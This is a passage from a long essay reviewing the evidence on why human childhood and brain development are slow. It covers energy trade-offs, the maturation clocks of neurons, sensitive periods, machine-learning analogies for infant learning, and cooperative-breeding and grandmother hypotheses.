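All these synapses use energy. Older estimates, cited in *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, put the brain's share of the body's resting energy use at 87 percent in newborns and 44 percent at age five. If these estimates were right, the brain's share would be highest at birth and fall from then on.

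Kuzawa and colleagues found a different pattern in *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (2014). They combined existing PET scans, which use a radioactive tracer to measure how much glucose each part of the brain takes up, with MRI measurements of brain volume. They multiplied uptake by volume to calculate the brain's total glucose use at each age, then compared this with how fast children gain weight. The glucose figures came from 36 people, according to Kazinform.

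| Brain's glucose use as a share of | Boys at birth | Girls at birth | Boys at peak | Girls at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resting energy use | 52.5% | 59.8% | 66.3% | 65.0% |
| Total daily energy needs | 35.4% | 38.7% | 43.3% | 43.8% |

The brain's total glucose use peaks at about age five, when it is twice an adult's. Its share of resting energy use peaks at about four, according to Northwestern University's *A Long Childhood Feeds the Hungry Human Brain* (2014). In Simon's *Inside the very hungry brains of preschoolers*, Kuzawa attributes the peak in energy use to a surplus of synapses. Brain growth can't account for it, because the brain has nearly finished growing by then.

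Weight gain slows as the brain's share of the body's energy rises, is slowest when that share peaks, and speeds up again as it falls. The relationship is nearly linear from infancy to about age 14. Kuzawa and colleagues conclude that the body grows slowly in childhood because the brain needs the energy.

The two curves match strikingly well, but they are averages from different groups of children, and many things change with age between birth and 14. A child's body might also grow slowly for some other reason, leaving more energy for the brain. One test is whether children whose brains use more energy than is normal for their age are also thinner or slower-growing. Aronoff, Ragin and colleagues (2022) came close to this in *Why do humans undergo an adiposity rebound?*, measuring blood flow to the brain, which tracks its glucose use, in 42 children under 13. Average blood flow peaked at 5.6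 years and body mass index was lowest at 4.9, much as the fuel account predicts. After adjusting for age, however, they found no relationship between a child's blood flow and body mass index (p ≈ 0.8). The study included too few children, each measured only once, to refute the trade-off, but the support for it still comes from averages.

Medical Xpress' *Glucose war between brain and brawn* (2014) outlines another objection, from the psychologist John Skoyles, that growing slowly saves too little energy. A rough calculation supports this. A five-year-old typically gains about 2 kg a year, or 5.5 grams a day. At 5.7 kilocalories per gram, the figure used above for fetal growth, doubling that rate would take another 31 kilocalories a day. At its peak, the brain uses 146 grams of glucose a day in girls and 167 in boys, or about 580 to 670 kilocalories. That is about twice what an adult's brain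 uses, a difference of around 300 kilocalories. Slow growth at age five therefore saves about a tenth of the extra energy the brain uses.

Staying small saves more energy. Apart from the brain, a five-year-old's body uses about 310 to 340 kilocalories a day at rest, or just under 20 per kilogram. A child who had grown fast enough to be 5 kg heavier would need nearly 100 more kilocalories a day at rest, plus the energy to move a larger body. The fuel account is more plausible in this form, in which years of slow growth keep the body's energy needs low while the brain's are high.

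Skoyles preferred a different explanation, that a small body protects the child's brain because it has less muscle to compete for glucose. Muscles working hard for long periods take glucose from the blood, and a child's brain is easily impaired when blood glucose drops. This fits children's tendency to avoid sustained, intense exertion, but the explanation is also based on what would be useful and has not been tested directly.

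There is better evidence that children's bodies trade one use of energy against another. Urlacher, Snodgrass and colleagues (2019), in *Constraint and trade-offs regulate energy expenditure during childhood*, found that children in a foraging and small-scale farming society used no more energy in total than children in industrialised countries, but used it differently. *A model for brain life history evolution* also shows that the idea is coherent. In its simulations, individuals must balance their energy budget, and the best growth strategy includes slow growth in childhood, while the brain needs a lot of energy, followed by a growth spurt.

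The energy budget can change over evolutionary time, however. *Metabolic acceleration and the evolution of human brain size and life history* found that humans use about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, after allowing for body size and activity, which is more than enough to fuel a larger brain. Reiches, Ellison and colleagues (2009), in *Pooled Energy Budget and Human Life History*, doubt that the brain has any net effect on growth. Smaller guts and less muscle may have offset its energy needs, and young humans and chimpanzees use similar amounts of energy per kilogram at rest. Reiches and colleagues look instead at the whole family's energy supply, in which food that a slow-growing child doesn't need can help its mother have another baby.

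The brain's demand for fuel might explain why a five-year-old is small. It explains less about a fifteen-year-old, whose brain uses a much smaller share of the body's energy, and it doesn't explain why the brain itself takes so long to mature.

### Slow because large

Hawkes and Finlay (2018) argue in *Mammalian brain development and our grandmothering life history* that the timetable follows from the brain's size. They use the event-score method, which covers 271 developmental events. These take about 30 days from conception in a mouse and about 1,000 in a human, a difference that adult brain size predicts well. By their account, humans develop for exactly as long as a mammal needs to build a brain of human size, and they have found no feature of the process in which humans are an exception.

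Placental mammals seem unable to speed up this schedule even when it would help. Sheep have to run soon after birth, and they can because they stay in the womb longer; the brain regions for running don't develop any faster. Guinea pigs are born with mature bodies and small brains, and their brains start developing later.

On this view, natural selection could have favoured larger brains and produced slow development as a by-product. Hawkes and Finlay point out that selection could instead have favoured longer development, which would produce a larger brain. They know of no physical law that fixes the pace of brain development. Marsupials build their brains more slowly than other mammals do, and chickens and ducks can speed up the development of one part of the brain before hatching.

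The event data stop at about age three, so the rule doesn't directly cover most of childhood, let alone pruning in the twenties. Neanderthals may also be an exception to the rule. Their brains were as large as ours, but *Human brain evolution* notes small differences in how their teeth developed, and Skoyles takes such evidence to mean that they grew up faster. If they did, brain size alone does not determine the length of childhood.

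### Neurons that keep their own time

Human cortical neurons grown from stem cells in a dish take months to mature, while mouse neurons take weeks. The human neurons are this slow even though they have plenty of glucose and no skull, birth canal or growing body to limit them. They keep the same pace when researchers transplant them into a mouse's brain. The 2026 review *Old enough to be a model?* reports that neurons made from human stem cells also mature more slowly than those made from chimpanzee and bonobo cells. Much of the timing must therefore be built into the cells.

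Mitochondria, which use oxygen to release energy from nutrients, help set the pace at which neurons mature. In *Mitochondria metabolism sets the species-specific tempo of neuronal development*, Iwata, Casimir and colleagues (2023) labelled neurons that had formed at the same time and tracked them as they aged. The mitochondria matured in three to four weeks in mouse neurons but took several months in human neurons. After two weeks, the mitochondria in mouse neurons could use more than ten times as much oxygen as those in human neurons.

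They then used drugs and genetic changes to make the mitochondria in human neurons more active. The neurons developed complex branches, became more excitable and formed working synapses weeks early. Suppressing mitochondrial activity in mouse neurons slowed their development. Since the pace of development changed in both directions, mitochondria help to set it and do not just mature alongside the rest of the cell.

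The human neurons contained more ATP, the molecule that cells use as ready energy, than mouse neurons of the same age. They also took in glucose and released much of it as lactate without burning it fully. So their low mitochondrial activity seems to be regulated, rather than a sign that they lack fuel.

A second part of the clock is epigenetic, meaning it involves chemical marks and proteins that control which genes a cell can readily use. Ciceri, Baggiolini and colleagues (2024), in *An epigenetic barrier sets the timing of human neuronal maturation*, found that young human neurons keep certain epigenetic factors that hold back maturation. Disabling several of these made the neurons mature early. Briefly blocking some of them in the precursor cells had a similar effect, so the pace of a neuron's development is partly set before the neuron forms.

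*Combined small-molecule treatment accelerates maturation of human pluripotent stem cell-derived neurons* describes a screen for drugs that make neurons mature faster. The screen measured several signs of maturity at once, to rule out drugs that merely made neurons grow longer branches. The best combination has four ingredients. Studer (2024), in *Identification of a chemical cocktail that drives the maturation of human neurons*, explains that some repress the epigenetic brakes while others stimulate processes that normally depend on electrical activity. The effect of this second group suggests that experience can change the pace of maturation, because experience reaches neurons as electrical activity.

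In a 2026 study, *Microglia Mitochondria Support Neuronal Maturation via Metabolic and Transcriptional Reprogramming*, researchers gave human neurons mitochondria from microglia, the brain's immune cells. A week later, the neurons were producing much more of their energy with oxygen, as maturing neurons do.

Some of the slowness also comes from a gene duplication. Human ancestors acquired extra copies of SRGAP2, and one of them, SRGAP2C, blocks the original. This makes dendritic spines mature more slowly and grow more densely, as CARTA's *Cortical Synapse Density* describes. *Human brain evolution* dates SRGAP2C to two to three million years ago, and Neanderthals had it too. Its effect is good evidence that synapses' slow maturation is not just a consequence of having a big brain, but weaker evidence that selection favoured slowness, because the gene also adds spines and selection might have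 favoured those.

A comparison with chimpanzees raises a similar doubt. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* describes transplants in which human neurons grew dendrites more slowly than chimpanzee neurons at first but eventually developed more complex ones. Human neurons may take longer partly because more complex dendrites take longer to grow.

These experiments don't show whether neurons that mature faster learn worse, because a neuron in a dish can fire and form synapses early without having anything to learn. Iwata and colleagues suggest using their methods to test how slow maturation affects plasticity and brain function, which would require animals that have to see, remember or solve something. The experiments have also sped up maturation by only weeks so far, which is a large gain in a laboratory but tiny compared with the decades that prefrontal pruning takes.

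### How sensitive periods open and close

Most of what neuroscientists know about sensitive periods comes from studies of vision. Many neurons in the visual cortex receive signals from both eyes. Covering one eye of a young animal for a few days makes most of these neurons respond mainly to the other eye, but it has much less effect in an adult.

The sensitive period opens when certain inhibitory neurons mature. These fast-firing cells quieten their neighbours by releasing a chemical called GABA. Once they work properly, a neuron responds mainly to signals that arrive close together in time, so inputs that are active together gain strength and others lose it. Mice with a genetic defect in GABA production never enter the sensitive period on their own. Diazepam, a sedative that strengthens GABA's effect, opens the period in these mice at any age and can open it early in normal mice. Raising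 animals in the dark delays both its opening and its closing. The period therefore depends on the state of the circuit and on experience, and only indirectly on age.

Several molecular mechanisms later end this period of high plasticity, and the adult brain remains less plastic partly because they continue to suppress change. Meshes of sugar-coated proteins, called perineuronal nets, form around the inhibitory neurons. Proteins in myelin stop nerve fibres from sprouting, and other molecules weaken the chemical signals that accompany attention.

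Removing a brake can restore some plasticity. Researchers have done this in adult rodents by dissolving the nets with an enzyme, giving the antidepressant fluoxetine, or keeping the animals in darkness for a while. They have also transplanted embryonic inhibitory neurons into young mice. This produced a second sensitive period after the normal one, which began when the transplanted cells were as old as the animal's own cells had been when they opened the first. In this case at least, the cells' internal timing also determines when the sensitive period begins.

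Attempts to reopen sensitive periods in people have had limited success. In a trial with adults who had a lazy eye, fluoxetine added nothing to the benefits of visual training. Reopening these periods may also put earlier learning at risk. Adult mice normally keep a fear memory even after training that suppresses the fear. If researchers dissolve the nets in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, before the mice learn to be afraid, the same training can erase the memory, as it does in very young mice. Closing a sensitive period seems to protect what an animal has learned.

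It is much less clear how far this applies to judgement or social behaviour. The prefrontal cortex has surplus synapses for a long time, but that alone does not prove that teenagers need some particular experience at that age. It is reasonable to argue that this region matures late because it combines information from the senses, and would be slow to stabilise while the sensory regions were still changing. This would explain the order of development better than it explains the number of years.

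### Limits of the body and settings for learning

For a brain emulation, it matters whether each part of this timetable exists only because brains are made of cells and run on glucose, or also affects what the brain learns.

| Part of development | Limit that software would lack | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Slow growth of the body | Energy and possibly glucose supply | Indirect, by keeping the child small and dependent |
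| Growth of the brain | Time and material to build cells and fibres | Provides the capacity, but need not be slow |
| Surplus synapses | Energy to maintain them | Gives experience more connections to select from |
| Pruning | Saves energy | Determines which connections remain |
| Myelination | Time to build the insulation | Changes the timing of signals and makes circuits more stable |
| Slow clock in the neurons | Possibly the time needed to build complex neurons | Determines how much experience arrives at each stage |
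| End of a sensitive period | No clear physical limit | Protects earlier learning |

Only the first two rows describe mainly physical limits. Pruning is the clearest example of a process that both saves energy and selects which connections to keep. A brain with unlimited energy could keep every synapse, but it would lose that selection. Software might achieve the same selection by weakening connections without deleting them, so the selection matters, not the physical removal.

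The neurons' clock is the hardest to classify. It could be slow because complex neurons take long to build, because slow wiring learns better, or for both reasons, and no one has yet done the experiments that could distinguish these possibilities. Changing this clock alone would clearly change the balance between maturation and experience. The number of spines takes more than 20 years to fall from its childhood peak to the adult level. If that process ran ten times faster while the child met people and events at the usual rate, only about two years of experience could shape the same connections. Speeding up the child's whole world by the same factor would avoid this problem, because each stage would still contain as much experience as before.

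## Explanations of long childhood as time for learning

Explanations based on limits on birth, energy and brain growth treat learning as something children do while they wait to mature. Other explanations hold that natural selection kept human development slow because the extra time to learn made children into better adults. The usual reasoning, as *The evolution of human altriciality and brain development in comparative context* puts it, is that a brain that develops largely after birth can fit its circuits to the surroundings in which the adult will live.

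Learning can explain the length of childhood only if the harm to adults from a shorter childhood would outweigh the benefits of shortening it. Evidence that children learn a great deal doesn't establish this. Infancy and later childhood also need separate arguments, because a ten-year-old can act on what they learn far more than a baby can.

### Infancy as pre-training

In *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model*, Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet (2024) start from the finding that human brains are fairly mature at birth. This suggests that immaturity does not explain why babies are helpless for so long, so they look to machine learning for another explanation.

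Engineers train neural networks in three main ways. In supervised learning, people supply the right answer for each example, such as the word "dog" for a picture of a dog. In reinforcement learning, the program acts and receives rewards. In self-supervised learning, the network predicts one part of its data from the rest, such as the next word in a sentence or a hidden patch of an image, so nobody has to label the data. A large network trained this way on enough data is called a foundation model. It can then learn many specific tasks with little further training, which is why engineers call the first stage pre-training.

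Cusack and colleagues argue that a young baby is in a similar position. It knows very few words before eight months, so it cannot learn much from other people's labels, and it cannot yet do enough to learn much from rewards for large movements. But it takes in a lot of information through its senses. The researchers propose that babies spend the helpless period finding patterns in this information, and that what they learn is not yet connected to the systems that name things or choose actions. Walking and talking develop quickly once those connections form.

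Their reason for thinking the delay is beneficial also comes from machine learning. A large network trained directly on one task tends to pick up accidental features of its examples and then perform badly on new ones. Larger networks therefore gain more from pre-training, and the human brain has more synapses than the largest networks in their comparison have parameters (adjustable connection strengths). In one line of work on simulated bodies, a network that had learned to walk had to be completely retrained before it could run. Networks trained first by observation alone, and then by practice with rewards, adapted to new movements much more easily.

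This shows that watching first can help, but not that being unable to move helps, since a foal can both watch and run on the day it is born. For the theory to explain helplessness, early action would have to interfere with learning general patterns, or at least add too little to be worth developing early. The simulated bodies offer some evidence for this, but engineers can start a network's practice whenever they like, whereas a baby that cannot move has to be carried, fed and guarded.

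### How much a baby learns from

Cusack and colleagues estimate that a baby sees a new object every ten seconds for ten waking hours a day and hears a million words a month, or about 1.3 million objects and 12 million words over the first year. The baby consumes about 270,000 kilocalories in that time, or about 310 kilowatt-hours. Cusack and colleagues conclude that infants need tens of thousands of times less data and energy than machines do, although in the caption to their energy comparison they give the energy gap as thousands of times.

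These are rough comparisons. The energy figure covers the baby's whole body, and the brain uses less than half of it. Ten seconds of looking at a cup from changing angles provides more information than one photograph of a cup. Babies also start with a brain whose basic structure natural selection has already shaped, and the comparison leaves out the resources that process used.

Babies' efficiency also makes the theory harder to defend, because if they can learn from so little, it is less obvious why they need a year. In *Toddlers’ Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self‐Supervised Object Learning*, Yu, Aubret and colleagues (2026) trained a self-supervised program on what toddlers looked at, recorded with head-mounted eye trackers. The program learned to represent objects well from only a few minutes of this material. Recognising objects is only a small part of what a baby has to learn, but learning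 can explain the length of infancy only if some part of it takes that long.

Cusack and colleagues have reason to expect human babies to have more time than other mammals to gather experience between stages of brain development. On the event-score model, each step of 0.1 in brain development multiplies a human's age since conception by 1.45, but a sheep's by only 1.34. But this difference follows from the general slowness of human brain development, and does not show that selection favoured the slowness because it gave babies more time for experience.

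### What brain scans of babies show

If the pre-training account is right, babies should have well-organised knowledge of the world before they can use it. O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues, including Cusack, tested this in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex* (2026). They scanned the brains of awake babies while showing them pictures from 12 categories, with three examples of each. After discarding scans with too much movement, they had data from 101 two-month-olds, 44 nine-month-olds and 17 adults.

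They measured how similar the brain's responses were for each pair of pictures and put these similarities in a table for each age group. They could then compare the babies' table with the adults', or with one made from a neural network's responses to the same pictures. In the high-level visual areas on the underside of the brain, the correlation with adults was already 0.58 at two months and rose to 0.65 at nine months. The babies' responses also separated animate from inanimate things, though a rubber duck counted as animate at every age. The correlation with a simple animate–inanimate division was 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults. Tests that measure how long babies look at things detect this distinction only at about ten months.

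The babies' responses also resembled those of the neural network, so a system can learn such categories from the statistics of what it sees, but this does not show that babies learned them this way. The results leave open how much of this organisation comes from experience and how much is present at birth (Nature Asia, 2026). O'Doherty (2025) offers some evidence that experience plays a role. Networks pre-trained on video from cameras worn by infants were better models of two-month-olds' visual cortex, but not of adults'.

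The early date raises another problem for the theory. If the main categories are in place at two months, most of the helpless period comes after that. Babies evidently continue to refine the categories, and one object-responsive region on the side of the brain was still very unlike an adult's at nine months (a correlation of 0.30). But Cusack and colleagues acknowledge that macaques, which are helpless for a much shorter time, develop visual representations quite similar to ours. They predict that a closer comparison will find features in the human brain that support specifically human skills.

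They also predict that the brain systems for classifying things and choosing actions, probably in the temporal and frontal lobes, become involved only after the helpless period. Evidence in their own review fits this poorly. Attention already engages the prefrontal cortex early in the first year, although the frontal lobes may do something different at that age. Newborns with disrupted connections in the networks for movement or executive control are also slower to develop motor skills.

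### Learning by acting

Zettersten, Foushee and Goddu argue in *‘Helpless’ infants are active, goal-directed agents* that babies act with goals from birth. They accept that babies learn from statistical patterns but reject the idea that this learning is at first separate from action. Newborns root for the breast, cry for help and seek eye contact. Between two and five months, babies start making sounds specifically to get an adult to respond, and the responses help them develop the sounds of speech.

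In the best-known evidence, babies of two or three months kick more when a ribbon connects their leg to a mobile above the cot, so that kicking moves it. *Infants and Mobiles* (Xu and Triesch, 2026) compared computer models of this behaviour. In the model that fitted best, the baby looks for the cause of the movement and, when something unexpected happens, acts to test its guesses. This model also reproduces the extinction burst, in which a baby whose kicks stop moving the mobile kicks harder for a while before giving up. If babies do learn in this way, some of their knowledge is connected to action almost from the start.

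This still leaves open whether acting makes babies learn better. *No evidence for curiosity-driven information selection advantage in infants' novel word learning* (2025) compared infants who chose what to learn about, by looking at it, with infants who were shown the same kind of material passively. All the groups remembered new words better than chance, and the infants who chose did no better than the others. However, when Yu and colleagues replaced toddlers' real eye movements with simulated alternatives, their program learned weaker representations. The program's learning was self-supervised, as Cusack and colleagues propose, but how well it learned depended on what the child did with its eyes. The two kinds of learning can therefore support each other. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026), Dupoux, LeCun and Malik likewise propose that machines switch between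 learning from observation and learning from action.

Zettersten and colleagues also object that children in different cultures start to sit or walk months apart, depending partly on how adults handle them, yet all learn to generalise. If a long period without movement were valuable pre-training, early walkers should be at a disadvantage later, but they also tend to talk earlier.

The objection is serious, but the correlation is less decisive than it seems, because healthy, fast-developing children may reach every milestone early, including the end of any pre-training they need. Children who walk early because their parents trained them to would provide better evidence. If they were no worse at learning later, the delay in walking would probably contribute little to mental development.

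Cusack and colleagues had already granted that infants shape their own experience through curiosity. Zettersten and colleagues refute only the strict version of the theory, in which a passive stage is followed by an active one. Their criticism does not apply to a looser version, in which babies learn mostly by observing at first and rely more on action as their bodies allow. That version is less distinctive, however, because almost everyone who studies infants could accept it.

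### Exploring through other people

Zettersten and colleagues suggest that helplessness instead gives babies a period of intensive social learning. Kliesch hypothesizes that babies who cannot fetch things learn to act through the people around them, which could explain how this works. In this hypothesis, unlike the pre-training account, the weak body itself matters because it determines what the baby has to pay attention to.

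Several observations fit this explanation. At two months, babies in Western societies have a face in view for about 15 minutes per waking hour, but by 12 months this has fallen to five minutes. Babies who have learned to reach for objects pay less attention to social signals than those who have not. At eight months, infants who watch an event with a partner remember what the partner attended to better than conflicting information they saw alone. This bias is gone by 12 months, when many infants can move around.

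Some animal experiments are consistent with this idea. Japanese macaques restrained in a chair gradually learned to pull in food with a rake, and restraint has also helped rhesus monkeys learn to recognise themselves in a mirror, which they do not normally do. Chimpanzees raised by people become more likely to share attention to an object with a human, but only after they can move about. The direct test would be to raise an ape with a human baby's motor limitations, which Kliesch rules out as unethical.

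The changes at 8 and 12 months are weaker evidence than they seem, because much else changes between those ages. Burkart and colleagues also question whether taking other people's perspective is a special product of human helplessness, since adults do it too. In a related effect, individuals working beside a partner keep the partner's task in mind as well as their own. Researchers have found this in several other primates and in rats, with no clear relation to how helpless the species is at birth. Kliesch could reply that humans do it more, but the hypothesis would then depend on measuring how much more.

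Kliesch does not say which trait selection originally favoured, so the hypothesis explains how human infants use their helplessness but not why they are helpless.

### Whether more time outside the womb helps

Burkart and colleagues criticise a different claim, that selection favoured earlier birth so that the brain could start learning sooner. They argue that if early experience were so valuable, premature babies whom doctors can keep healthy should benefit from getting more of it, but they do worse. In a study of 1.2 million Danish children, those born more prematurely had lower school grades at 15 or 16, even after researchers allowed for illness and family background. Among the 227,403 males whose intelligence was tested at 18, those born more prematurely also scored lower. Hospitals now shield premature babies from light, noise and handling, because those protected from stimulation seem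 to do best.

This is good evidence that earlier is not always better. It does not show that human birth is too early, or that experience in the normal first months is unimportant. Babies born early would do worse even if selection had set the normal time of birth at the best moment for learning. To find out whether humans lose or gain by being born some weeks less mature than other apes, researchers would need healthy babies who had stayed in the womb for those extra weeks, and there are none.

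The criticism also does not affect the main claim of Cusack and colleagues, who deny that human babies are born especially early. They think the important period is the year or so of helplessness after birth, not the few weeks by which birth might have moved.

### Helpless babies and clever parents

In all the accounts above, the baby benefits from its own learning. Piantadosi and Kidd (2016), in *Extraordinary intelligence and the care of infants*, instead propose that babies' helplessness selected for intelligence in their parents. Helpless babies need clever parents, clever parents need large brains, and a species with large brains has to give birth earlier, which makes its babies even more helpless. Brain size and helplessness could therefore increase together without any outside pressure.

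Their model has three equations. The first gives the radius of a child's head at age x, in months from conception, for an adult radius of R:

g(x, R) = R · exp(−b · e^(−c·x)), with b = 37.1 and c = 0.42.

The second gives the chance of surviving a birth at age T, when a head of radius V = 5.48 cm, typical of a human newborn, has an even chance of passing:

P(birth) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(V − g(T, R)))).

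The third gives the chance of surviving from birth to maturity, which takes M months, with parents of intelligence I:

P(childhood) = exp(−M · γ / I), with γ = 0.4.

Doubling the parents' intelligence halves the rate at which children die. To draw their survival map, Piantadosi and Kidd set intelligence equal to the adult head radius. Multiplying the two probabilities then gives these chances of reaching maturity:

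| Adult head radius | Born at 8 months | Born at 12 months | Born at 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 cm | 33% | 44% | 69% |
| 8.4 cm (human) | 55% | 17% | 6% |
| 10 cm | 59% | 6% | 1% |

In Piantadosi and Kidd's model, a species can do well with either a small brain and well-developed young or a large brain and early births, but a large brain with late births is disastrous. Among species whose young are born at eight months, larger brains improve survival, and as brain size increases, the best time for birth becomes slightly earlier. In simulations of 1,000 individuals over 100 generations, populations that started with large enough brains and early enough births evolved even larger brains and earlier births, while others evolved smaller brains and later births. Piantadosi and Kidd acknowledge that the model therefore does not explain how human ancestors came to have the brain size and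 birth timing needed to start this feedback.

The model's numbers are far from those of real humans. At nine months of pregnancy, the first equation gives a head radius of 3.6 cm, well below the 5.48 cm of a real newborn. The model also defines maturity as the point when a child's head reaches 99 percent of adult size, which in these equations happens less than a year after birth at nine months. The model is meant to show that feedback is possible, and it applies at most to infancy.

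A bigger problem is the assumption that larger brains forced earlier births. Pregnancy got longer as brains grew in the human lineage, and human newborns seem to be only slightly less mature than those of other apes. If brain size and early birth are so weakly linked, there is little to drive the feedback loop. Dunsworth (2016), in *Thank Your Intelligent Mother for Your Big Brain*, adds that babies may have become harder to care for without any change in their brains. Footprints in Tanzania show that some hominins had lost the grasping foot by 3.6 million years ago, so their babies would have had more trouble clinging to a mother who walked upright.

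To test the idea, Piantadosi and Kidd compared 23 groups (genera) of non-human primates. They used age at weaning as a measure of how helpless the young are, and the combined results of many cognitive tasks as a measure of adult intelligence. The two were strongly related (a rank correlation of 0.62), and remained so after allowing for shared ancestry. Weaning age still predicted intelligence when they controlled for brain or body size in 18 ways, though in two cases the result fell just short of significance. Many of these controls are versions of the same measurement, so they amount to fewer than 18 separate tests.

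Weaning age is a poor measure of helplessness at birth, however, because it measures how long mothers nurse, and primates with large brains tend to do everything slowly. Humans, who were not in the comparison, are an exception. Dunsworth points out that they wean early for an ape of their size. Human young would therefore appear less dependent than those of chimpanzees, because weaning age leaves out the years when others feed a weaned child. *The degree of altriciality and performance in a cognitive task* also reports that helplessness and cognitive performance evolved together, but this could be because clever parents can keep helpless young alive, because helpless young become clever adults, or because something else affects both.

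The role of parental intelligence is the least tested part of the explanation. Piantadosi and Kidd cite evidence that in developing countries, deaths before age five fall by about 8 percent for every extra year of the mother's schooling. But schooling is different from intelligence, and it changes a mother's knowledge of medicine and her access to it. A skilled parent may well save a baby's life, but having more helpers of ordinary skill may also do so.

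### Childhood as an investment in skill

None of these accounts extends far beyond the age at which children walk and talk. Learning can explain the remaining years only if its benefits come much later. Piantadosi and Kidd list an earlier theory, published by Kaplan and colleagues in 2000, that ties human intelligence to diet and long life. The argument for childhood as an investment is that people live on foods that are nutritious but hard to get, such as large animals and deeply buried roots, and that learning to get them takes years of practice. Young people produce less than they eat during those years, but as adults they produce enough to make up the deficit by feeding the next generation.

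We can estimate roughly how much the extra years of learning would have to increase reproduction to make up for the delay. Suppose a share m of young people dies each year, and an adult raises b surviving children per year. If maturity comes a year later, a share m of those who would have become parents die first, so b has to rise by a factor of 1/(1 − m) to compensate. Humans start reproducing about seven years later than chimpanzees. If 1 percent of young people die each year, seven more years of preparation have to raise b by at least 7 percent. If 5 percent die each year, the increase has to be at least 43 percent. The real threshold is higher because women stop being fertile long before the end of a normal life, so a late start also shortens their reproductive years.

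The calculation shows why long lives and long childhoods go together, but it does not show that the gain comes from skill. A bigger body can also raise b. Larger women can carry larger babies and store more energy, and larger adults can dig, carry and fight better. In species where adult mortality is low, selection favors growing for longer before reproducing, even if there is nothing to learn. Low mortality is therefore a rival explanation, in which the delay evolved because of growth and children learn during it.

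Foraging is hard to interpret for the same reason. A teenager who brings home more food than a six-year-old has had more practice, but also has longer legs, stronger arms and adult teeth. Digging out a deep root depends heavily on strength, and covering a lot of ground depends on stride. Dunsworth describes weaned children as too immature in muscles, skeleton and mind to find and process all their own food. Finding out how much of the improvement is learned would require comparing people of the same size with different amounts of practice.

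Timing is a further problem for the investment theory. If a hunter keeps improving into his thirties, hunting is hard to learn, but that does not explain why he was physically immature at 15. People go on learning after they have children, so the theory has to explain why learning must come before reproduction. Possible reasons are that beginners fail too often to support children, or that a learner with a small body needs less food.

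### Exploring first

The psychologist Alison Gopnik offers one such reason, that childhood is a time for exploring and adulthood is a time for using what one has found. Cusack and colleagues describe the theory through simulated annealing, a computer method for finding the best solution to a problem. A program that accepts only improvements soon gets stuck on a solution that is better than similar ones but much worse than the best. Simulated annealing avoids this by sometimes accepting a worse solution. In the standard version, it accepts a solution that is worse by d with probability e^(−d/t), where t is called the temperature. With d = 1, the probability is 61 percent at a temperature of 2, but less than 1 percent at 0.2. The temperature starts high, so the program tries many solutions, and then falls, so the program gradually settles on one.

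A child can try things that do not work because others feed and protect it. A protected childhood therefore has a benefit beyond practice, since an adult with a family to feed would bear the consequences of every failed experiment. The theory also fits the late maturing of the prefrontal cortex, which helps people stick to a goal. Unlike pre-training, the theory does not require a switch from one kind of learning to another at the end of infancy, so it can apply to a ten-year-old as well as a baby.

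But a child who makes erratic choices may be exploring, or may be unable to stick to a plan. Erratic choices support the theory only when children discover something useful that adults missed by settling on an option too soon. Adults also start with more knowledge, so they may have good reason to ignore an option.

The comparison with simulated annealing doesn't predict how long childhood should be either. Cooling more slowly usually leads to a better solution, but each further delay helps less. How long it is worth exploring depends on how hard the problem is and how great a burden the delay imposes, and nobody has an independent measure of how hard the problem is for humans. If other people bear most of the burden, exploring could be worthwhile for many years, but then their help is as important to the explanation as the child's learning.

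### Grandmothers and other helpers

Burkart and colleagues think this help came first. Species with larger brains mature later and leave longer gaps between births, so they have fewer young. Beyond a certain brain size, a population could not replace the individuals it loses. Burkart and colleagues estimate this limit at about 665 cubic centimetres for primates whose mothers raise their young alone. Female gorillas have brains of 434 cubic centimetres, and women have brains of 1,213. Burkart and colleagues conclude that human ancestors must already have been sharing the care of children before their brains grew so large.

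Humans can sustain such slow development only if births are closer together than in chimpanzees, which depends on other people's help. Suppose a woman has her first child at 19 and her last by 40, and half of her children survive to adulthood. With the average forager gap of 3.7 years between births, she has six or seven children, of whom about three grow up. With a gap of five and a half years or more, as in chimpanzees, she has at most four, of whom two grow up. That is just enough to replace the two parents, but not to make up for women who die young or have no children.

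Fossil teeth suggest that early weaning and shared care came before large brains. Burkart and colleagues date the start of extensive sharing to around two million years ago, when early members of our genus lived in dry savannas with an unreliable food supply. Comparisons with living species are less conclusive. The only other primates that rely as heavily on helpers are marmosets and tamarins, which usually have twins. In data on 26 primate species, those with more help have slightly smaller brains at birth relative to adult brain size, but twinning may be responsible. Estimates of the brain-size limit also come from living primates, so they may not apply to extinct hominins, which might have reproduced differently.

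In *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition*, Hawkes (2023) argues that large brains followed from long life, slow maturing and short gaps between births. Hawkes supposes that the young of our common ancestor with chimpanzees fed themselves once they were weaned, as ape young do now. When human ancestors moved into places where small children could not manage the available foods, somebody else had to feed the children. Women past childbearing age could do this, and according to the grandmother hypothesis, those who stayed strong for longer left more surviving grandchildren, so selection favoured longer lives. Lower adult mortality then made it worthwhile to mature later, which led to larger brains because brains that develop for longer grow larger.

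The grandmother account reverses the investment theory, in which difficult skills make a long childhood worthwhile. It holds that children mature late because adults live long, and that the large brain that makes difficult skills possible is partly a by-product. An advantage of this account is that it does not depend on learning being worth every year it takes. Its weakness is that it relies on a fixed link between the duration of development and brain size, which researchers have established mainly for the first few years.

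Both accounts of shared care also offer a different reason why human babies are so socially skilled. Hawkes draws on the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy, who proposed that babies dependent on several people were more likely to survive if they were better at engaging a distracted mother, an aunt or a grandmother. Burkart and colleagues expect this pressure to peak at around age three, rather than in the first months, because by then a new sibling takes most of the mother's time and the older child still cannot feed itself. If they are right, the social skills that later let children learn so much from others first evolved because they helped children get fed.

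Help from others could also have made learning more important over time. Once children had years of protected dependence, for whatever reason, each generation could teach them more, and adults could come to rely on techniques that took a long childhood to learn. Kliesch notes that culture can change living conditions enough to lead to further genetic change. Difficult skills may therefore have begun as a use for spare time and later kept childhood from getting shorter again.

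## What happens when early experience is missing, late or early

Children normally gain experience as they grow, so if three-year-olds can do something that one-year-olds cannot, the reason may be two more years of experience or of growth. To separate these, researchers look for children who missed an ordinary experience, had it years late, or had it weeks early.

### A trial of foster care in Bucharest

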